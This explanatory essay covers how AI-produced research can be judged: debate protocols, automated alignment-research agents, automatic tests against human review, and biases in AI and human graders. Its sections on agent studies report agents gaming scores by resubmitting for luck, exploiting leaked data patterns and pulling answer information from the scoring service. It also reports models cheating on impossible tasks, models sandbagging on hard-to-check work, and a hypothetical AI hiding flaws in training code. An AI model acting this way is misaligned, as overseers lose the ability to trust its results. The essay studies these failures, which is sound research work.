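Bob can refute a false argument only if he can find what is wrong with it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses *obfuscated arguments*, which contain an error that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an analysis of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob has enough computing power to work out which. If Bob has to name the faulty step and picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

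Reading Alice's private reasoning wouldn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, since an honest debater may need 1,000 correct steps. But if she accepts every argument that Bob fails to refute, she will reward the false one. The prime-number debate avoids this problem only because it assumes that Bob can count the primes in each half.

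In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, still divides the argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice can challenge a probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%. This implies one wrong step on average, which is correct. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only

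*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

To challenge Bob successfully, Alice would have to know which step is wrong. She can't tell, so she can't show that Bob's probabilities are worse than the true ones. Her ignorance of the flaw protected the false argument in ordinary debate, but here it prevents her from defending it.

However, Bob could also say 99.9% about every step of a correct argument. Each estimate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet the conclusion would again appear to have a 37% chance of being true. The method therefore assumes that the honest debater has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An average over 1,000 trials can be stable because a slight doubt about each trial hardly moves it, but a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right is unstable because the slight doubts compound.

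As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one if there is a stable argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since designed rules and proved that no other protocol can beat them on the same class of problems if it can only ask for human judgements without knowing how people reach them. These results are mathematical, so they can't show how many research questions have stable arguments. They also still depend on a judge who answers the small questions correctly.

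### What the judge has to get right

The judge needs to follow the disputed step and check the evidence for it, but she doesn't need to understand the whole subject. She has to accept that one refuted point can decide the debate, even if the loser's other points sound convincing. Irving and colleagues also want her to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be answered with confidence. If she rewards this too readily, both debaters will learn to say that nobody knows the answer.

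In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) used a simple mathematical model to show that a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

A majority vote can correct for occasional random mistakes. If 101 judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of question, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

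Their own results give this idea some support. When people's separate votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the human judges added nothing. Discussion helped a panel of seven AI judges with different models and personas, but not a panel of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies a related problem in people with a single AI adviser. Carro and colleagues wrote a false belief about the topic into some AI judges' instructions. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to a still low 20.2%.

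Training would make such a bias more harmful. Suppose the hospital manager firmly believes that two published reports always describe two different groups of patients. Bob will lose every time he points out that the groups overlap, however clearly he quotes the dates. He will learn to stop mentioning it, and Alice will learn that she can count the same patients twice without losing.

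## The case for letting measured results decide

A new trial of the blood test would avoid the hospital manager's bias. The hospital could recruit new patients, test their blood, give them all the drug and count how many respond. The model's answer implies that patients who test positive will respond 13 percentage points more often than the rest, and the researcher's implies 9. The count would show which answer was closer, whatever the manager believes about published reports.

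People who hold this view think a test should replace the grader's opinion wherever a test is available. A long or confident answer can sway a reader, but it doesn't change how many patients respond to a treatment. The same test also applies to the researcher's work and the model's, so neither can benefit from a grader who favors it.

Measured results still contain random error. Suppose the hospital recruits 200 patients who test positive and 200 who test negative, and 35% of the first group and 26% of the second respond. The difference is 9 points, as the researcher predicted, but its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 18, which also includes the model's prediction of 13. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 8,000 patients in total.

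Training and testing a small AI model can take less than an hour, so some of the best evidence for this view comes from AI research.

### Agents and researchers on the same problem

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared AI agents with human experts in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops Claude.

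They studied ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they chose a small AI model that had it. The task was to invent a training method that reduced the fault without damaging the model's other abilities.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the literature, described a method in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents had to finish each description before they saw the result, so they couldn't change their reasoning to fit it. Another AI system read their code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.

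The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues ran all the experiments, turning each idea into a working program and training the small model with it three times.

The same separate program scored the agents' methods and the researchers' by loading each trained model and running the tests. The agents knew the names of the tests that counted but never saw the questions.

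### How the evaluator calculated the score

Each fault had between three and five public tests, or benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

*closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)*

The baseline is the small model's score before training, and the optimum is 1, a perfect score. If training raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A negative fraction means training made the fault worse.

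The evaluator combined these fractions with a *geometric mean*, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps. The ordinary average is about 0.57, but the geometric mean is only 0.4:

*(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4*

If the last fraction were zero, the whole score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

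A method could still have succeeded by damaging the small model in some other way, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow written instructions. The evaluator disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This check was lenient, because with 200 or 300 questions per test it allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

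Each fault had a held-out test that the agents couldn't open. For prompt injection, where an AI system obeys instructions hidden in a document, the held-out test changed the setting to an agent using software tools.

### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on every held-out test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained.

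On all seven faults for which there were human ideas, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Anthropic's most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the researchers' figure averages the ideas of six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by 20%, a much smaller lead.

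Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because an agent whose method failed could look at the score and try again, while a researcher submitted an idea and never saw the result. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas, given more time and better incentives.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 methods, so it probably includes some luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points too high on average, while the best of four human ideas will be only about 3 points too high. That much luck can't explain a gap between 85% and 20%, but it could explain part of a narrow lead.

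The team also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas seem to have added little here, although all the agents had read the same human-written literature.

The result is good evidence that agents can find measurable improvements quickly and cheaply. To find out whether they are better researchers than humans, someone would have to give human researchers the same 48 hours and a score after every attempt.

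### When a method only learns the test

An agent can raise a score without fixing the fault that the test is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a team of agents that they scored on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks that the team hadn't worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

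When the experiment was repeated with disguised harmful requests, there was almost no transfer to other benchmarks. Some methods got high scores by making the small model refuse nearly everything, and one left it answering only 6% of harmless requests. These methods were caught only because somebody had thought to include a separate check.

A few agents also tried to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the review may have missed other cases.

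The tests didn't remove opinion completely either. Some benchmarks used an AI model to grade written answers. In Petri, an auditing tool, one AI system invents awkward situations for another, and an AI judge scores the second system's behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The winner's extra progress on the benchmarks brought no visible improvement in the audit, though the difference between the two methods is small enough to be chance.

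In a further experiment, scored entirely by Petri, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is impressive if Petri's AI judge is reliable, but hard to interpret otherwise.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

An earlier study let its human researchers iterate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how well a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

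The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The strong student learned from the teacher's error-prone labels, and the team measured how much of the gap between them it recovered:

*gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

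Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the actual share they recovered was 23%. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week, and they could invent methods while the researchers adapted existing ones.

The agents also found ways to game the score. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so the student no longer needed the teacher. Others kept whichever run got lucky, or extracted information about the answers from the scoring service. No one on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team blocked some of them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

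The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 97% doesn't come from a true held-out test. Results on new subjects are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The programming result was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming worse.

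Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is small enough to be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it had recovered 78% of the gap, while another method had recovered 97%. The failure is therefore little evidence about the better method, but it does show that a good result on small models may not carry over to a commercial one. The team suspects that a better way of reading the large model's preferences would have helped.

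### What tests miss in software

Programmers have long used automatic tests to check whether code works. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compared such tests with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written tests for their solutions. The AI didn't see those tests.

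The AI's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's reviewers then read one attempt from each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
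| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests detected whether the main function worked, but they hardly distinguished between attempts on anything else because they weren't written to do so. METR estimated that the four successful attempts would each need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

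The study is small, the AI system dates from early 2025, and both projects have unusually high standards. None of the 15 attempts succeeded, which is still consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as about 20%. But a newer system could pass more tests and still have the same hidden faults, so its test results alone wouldn't show whether they were gone.

Defenders of measured results can reply that the projects should add more tests. This would work for formatting, which software can easily check, but not for documentation, since someone has to read an explanation to find out whether it helps.

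### Is judging research easier than doing it?

If a question has no test, someone has to judge the answer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and later a co-author of the April study, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that this needn't be a serious obstacle because "evaluation is easier than generation". AI systems could then produce most of the research while people concentrated on checking it.

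Leike gives examples from many fields. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies can assess employees in much less time than the employees spend working. Most computer scientists believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

His most relevant example is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of decisions even though, by his estimate, four reviews take about 12 hours in total and writing a paper takes more than 1,000.

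That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers are rejections. The figures from the experiment imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that did so at random would agree about 63% of the time:

*0.25² + 0.75² ≈ 0.63*

The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Leike has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on these figures. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, even a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended his claim to academic research in general.

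He accepts that checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine, and scrambling a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the scrambled version. Work designed to deceive the grader may also be much harder to check, which is a hostile form of the informed oversight problem. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in training code by controlling the supposedly random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

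Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Reviewers can normally run a program to see what it does, but that would be unsafe if they suspected it contained an attack. Rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Joe Carlsmith makes the answer depend on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them:

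- In "number go up" work, the main question is whether a measurement improved. Both Anthropic studies are of this kind.
- In *normal science*, researchers also have to interpret results and choose good experiments, but new data or mathematical proof can correct them.
- In *conceptual research*, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof is available when they have to decide.

For the blood test, measuring response rates in a new trial belongs to the first kind, and working out why the eight trials disagree belongs to the second. Arguing about whether the test will still be useful in twenty years, when doctors may have different drugs, belongs to the third. That question has a true answer, but the hospital has to decide before anyone can know it.

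Carlsmith classes research as conceptual based on the available evidence, not on how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because scientists could check its mathematics and predictions. Research can also move from one kind to another. He classes the original proposal for AI debate as conceptual, although researchers later tested it in experiments.

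Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing empirical alignment research to AI systems, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Their record in philosophy and long-range forecasting is much weaker, with disagreements that last for generations. He therefore suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to improve methods for judging the rest.

He also points out that developers can try again if an idea for making an AI system more capable fails, but they may not get a second chance if they rely on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

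### Errors that reviewers don't catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most direct argument against relying on reviewers. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can reliably verify success, from *fuzzy* ones, where reasonable experts may disagree.

People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. They can't easily write down what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one immediately. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. They gave it up only after experiments and a new theory forced them to.

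Alignment researchers have to judge whether good behaviour in tests means that an AI system will behave well after release. They also have to combine many studies into one estimate of risk when the studies may share a mistaken assumption. Even the Anthropic studies required this kind of judgement, because people had to choose benchmarks that represented the faults they cared about.

The central argument is that when developers train a model on reviewers' approval, training makes only the errors that reviewers notice rarer, because the errors they miss don't lower the reward.

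Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 20 | 33% | about 19 |

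The work has improved, and reviewers miss fewer errors than before. But they now catch only a third of the errors, so a favourable review is weaker evidence about those that remain. If training also increases the number of subtle errors, for instance because such errors make a conclusion look stronger, the total missed can rise. With 30 subtle errors, reviewers would miss about 28. The argument therefore shows that errors will collect where reviewers don't look, but whether their number rises depends on how training affects the subtle ones.

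Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make matters worse in other ways. AI mistakes may differ from human ones, so reviewers won't know what to look for. For example, an AI agent might give a file a name that reveals to the AI system under test what the test is about. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Correlated errors could make several flawed studies appear to confirm each other.

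None of this requires the AI system to be malicious. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports an impression that AI systems barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. It attributes related behaviour to the way developers grade such tasks in training. This is one observer's judgement, but it fits the prediction that AI systems put effort where graders can detect it.

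### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Bowkis's team and Leike could both be right about different tasks. They disagree about whether reviewers will still be able to judge research once AI systems have had a lot of practice at pleasing them.

The evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. That supports Leike's view, but those methods came with a score, and the team expects ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward only results. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment, undeserved credit grew during training with a weaker AI grader, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict, but not with a stronger one. This suggests that the grader's quality matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which of the two graders human experts would resemble.

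To find out, researchers need questions that are hard for the reviewers but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after the AI system's training data ends, so the AI can't have read the result. They also suggest giving non-experts work that specialists can judge reliably. Carlsmith proposes having physicists from other fields use an AI system to reproduce recent results in string theory that were left out of its training data.

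Such an experiment would best distinguish the two views by comparing the same model before and after training on reviewers' approval. The reviewers would grade both versions' work, and specialists who had the answers would then count the errors. If the reviewers still caught most of the important errors in much less time than the research took, Leike's claim would have passed a serious test. If their approval rose while the share of errors they caught fell, Bowkis and colleagues' warning would be right for that kind of research, and the result would be worse still if the number of missed errors also rose.

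Bowkis and colleagues also want one team to instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team searches for them with AI help. This exercise would show which errors each kind of review misses. But deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that arise in training, so the exercise can't replace the before-and-after comparison.

Conceptual research is the hardest to test because it has few agreed answers. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree about narrower questions, such as whether an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Experimenters could start with those judgements, though a reviewer who can recognise a forceful objection may still be wrong about whether an AI system is safe.

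## Whether graders favour one side

A grader who can judge research may still prefer an answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the model and the researcher both notice that two blood-test trials share their patients, and hand in equally good answers. A grader might favour one of them because of:

- its *source*, such as a person, an AI system or the grader's own developer
- its *form*, such as its length, its polish or its place in the order
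- its *conclusion*, if it agrees with what the grader already believes.

A bias towards a style can look like a bias towards a source. An AI grader may favour its developer's models only because it rates their style highly, and hiding the models' names wouldn't remove that bias.

### AI graders and their own work

*Self-preference* is an AI grader's tendency to overrate its own work or its developer's. Other researchers noticed it in 2023, but the usual reference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had AI models compare pairs of texts and found that self-preference was correlated with the ability to recognise one's own writing. Recognition may cause the preference, or both may come from familiarity with a style.

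A grader may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looked at cases in which the grader's own answer was objectively worse. On a set of programming problems, eleven AI models still preferred their own answer in 40% to 68% of these cases on average. Choosing at random would give 50%, so many of these figures could reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism.

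Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate the two by dividing one error rate by another:

*ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes*

A grader that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

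Twelve AI models wrote answers and then graded them all against rubrics. In two of the three tests, a program could check every rubric item, such as whether a text contained commas or code passed a particular test. The third used medical conversations, with the majority vote of five large models as the reference. The table gives the ratios for five of the graders.

| Grader | Programming | Following instructions | Medical conversations |
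|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 comes from rare mistakes, since 97% of its verdicts on the programming items were correct. Strong models' failures may also be harder to spot, which could look like bias. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers by how often the twelve graders judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still above 7 in each of the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was only 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias.

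On the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself four to five extra points out of 100 relative to how it treated the other models, which could change the order of closely matched systems. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11, while the two Llama models did not strongly favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports a similar spread on chatbot questions, from graders that underrated their own answers by 38% to ones that overrated them by 90%, so no single correction would suit all of them.

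Self-preference was stronger on rubric items about communication than on items about accuracy. In a research rubric, a grader could therefore show more favouritism when judging whether a paper reads like a journal article than when checking whether a file exists.

AI graders may also favour the work of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested AI systems that grade descriptions of pictures. In nine of twelve pairings, graders based on the Qwen model overrated another Qwen-based system. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own faulty description, while most other graders scored that description below their own average.

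### Bias or better work?

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, which may be a sign of self-preference. But *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing the scores a grader gives to different models can suggest bias when the other models simply produce worse work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) solves this by subtracting a trusted score for each answer from the grader's own. Research usually has no trusted score, but the grader's scores can be compared with those from other developers' graders.

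Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how 24 AI models behave under pressure, for instance when a user insists that they approve a bad business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and Claude models took the top two places. To check whether the grader had favoured Claude models, Petrova and Burden had models from two other companies grade about 450 of the same conversations.

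| Grader | Average score | Claude models' lead over the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 0.35 |

Claude's 0.34 looks suspicious until one sees the other two figures. Subtracting the outsiders' average lead from Claude's gives a simple estimate of its bias:

*0.34 − (0.39 + 0.35) / 2 = −0.03*

If anything, Claude gave Claude models slightly lower scores than its competitors did. GPT-5.2 was much stricter than the other graders, but it was strict with everyone, so this doesn't count as favouritism. After adjusting for how differently the graders used the scale, Petrova and Burden found a remaining bias of 0.01 points.

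This method can't detect a preference that all three graders share. If they learned from similar texts to like the cautious tone that Claude models use, each would give Claude a lead and the subtraction would remove it. Petrova and Burden also had people score 50 conversations, and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's, where 1 is a perfect match. That makes a large shared error less likely, although people and Claude often pointed to different faults when they gave similar scores.

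### Does the grader's developer affect integrity verdicts?

GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the winner in *Into the Unknown*, so its verdicts on research integrity needed an outside check. In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 submissions with the same instructions and rubric.

The two graders gave the same overall integrity verdict on 22 submissions. Claude passed 12 submissions and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The table shows the average share of integrity conditions that each grader marked as failed.

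| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents | Agents with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions regraded | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Failed by GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 16.7% | 27.6% |
| Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3% | 8.1% | 23.9% |
| Difference in points | −2.2 | −8.6 | −3.8 |

Proportionally, Claude was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents than towards those of its own developer, Anthropic. It failed OpenAI's agents 63% less often than GPT-6 Astra did, Anthropic's 51% less often and the rest 13% less often. In percentage points, the gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, at 8.6 points, but it couldn't have been that large for OpenAI's because GPT-6 Astra had failed them on only 3.5% of the conditions.

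The differences between the groups are also small enough to be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two graders ran in different software and had different access to the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out a preference for the grader's own developer. They also didn't ask an expert to settle the verdicts on which the two graders disagreed, so nobody knows which grader was more accurate.

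Both graders found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, and a third measurement also puts those agents ahead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that uses no AI model and tries to trace each number in a paper to the matching result in the agent's files. On average it traced 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The program could process only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, but the lead of OpenAI's agents is unlikely to come entirely from graders favouring them. The number of papers that pass is much less certain than that lead.

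Some published figures have no outside grader. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate all Claude versions' work equally, the 26% is too high but most of the rise is real. If they overrate newer versions' work more, part of the rise is also an error. Ratings of the same work by another company's model would help, as they did for Petrova and Burden.

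### Work with an AI label

People can also be biased by who they think wrote a text. To measure this bias properly, researchers have to show the same text under different labels. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence instead compares different human and AI texts, which confuses the effect of the label with the effect of writing quality.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers favoured text labelled as human when they compared human and AI imitations of a literary style. They chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. AI graders also favoured texts with a human label, even when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

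*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found the same preference when readers compared rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Readers couldn't tell human and AI texts apart without labels, but they favoured the text labelled "Human Generated" by more than 30%, whether or not the label was true.

The penalty for AI work depends on what graders are asked to rate. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people thought an AI adviser less competent than a human one but rated the advice just as highly. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers rated AI synopses lower when they learned who had written each one, but did not lower their ratings of human synopses. When readers believed that an AI had written everything, they rated both kinds lower for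 readability.

None of these experiments involved experts grading research. An expert with an hour and the trial reports has better evidence than a label, so the effect may well be smaller. But if the effect exists, it lowers the model's win rate with human graders, while self-preference raises that rate with AI graders from the same developer. Human and AI graders could then disagree about a model even if they would give its work the same score without knowing or recognising its source.

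### Length and order

Newer AI graders favour long answers less than their reputation suggests. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen AI graders and found that the weaker ones partly ranked answers by length, while the most capable were nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in any of 21 graders on a standard set of chatbot questions, though it warns against assuming the same for other tasks.

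A longer answer may score higher because graders favour length, or because it is more complete and deserves the score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these two explanations by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Llama preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. Every model tested still preferred a complete answer to one cut short in at least 88% of cases.

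Order bias is easy to measure, because researchers can show each pair twice and swap the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second summary shown.

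But in *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two larger Claude models had very little order bias on average. The same grader can evidently be fair on one task and badly biased on another, so a developer has to test it on the kind of work it will grade.

### Graders who have already seen an answer

A grader who has no opinion about a question may get one from the model. *Confirmation bias* tested this with two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. An AI system answered about 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

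In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the AI and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the AI's first answer. Half of them read an AI-written argument for each side before the conversation. Reading these arguments didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

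The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. They read the AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half received a list of points to look up, written by the same AI. The list made no difference overall, with 73% correct with it and 74% without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

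People may have looked mainly for evidence that the AI was right, or counted every true detail in its argument as support for the conclusion. The topics were also difficult, and a search can mislead even someone who has no opinion. Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. However, two of them got 88% and 90% right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With only ten people in the group, this is no more than a hint that seeing the AI's answer holds back the best researchers.

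Something similar could happen with the blood test. If the grader reads the model's recommendation first and then checks the summaries of six of the eight trials, finding all six correct will make her more confident, even though the error is in the two she didn't check.

### What training does to half a point

A small bias may hardly affect a report and still take over a model in training. Suppose a model writes ten drafts, and each deserves 6 points. Two of them open with a confident summary, a style that the grader overrates by half a point. The average score is then 6.1 when it should be 6:

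*(2 × 6.5 + 8 × 6) / 10 = 6.1*

The two drafts with the summary always win. If the developer trains the model to imitate them, it will soon open every draft with a summary. Its average score will rise to 6.5, which will look like progress even though the drafts are no better.

Real graders also make random errors, which slow this down. If those errors have a standard deviation of one point, a draft with the summary beats a plain one about 64% of the time. If the grader compares random pairs of drafts in each round and the model learns to write like the winners, the share of drafts with the summary grows from 20% to 48% after five rounds and 80% after ten.

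Quality can also fall. If a draft loses 0.4 points for leaving out the comparison of recruitment dates, a draft with the summary and no comparison gets 6.1, while a plain draft that makes the comparison gets 6. The model therefore learns to skip the comparison, even though the grader deducts points when it is missing.

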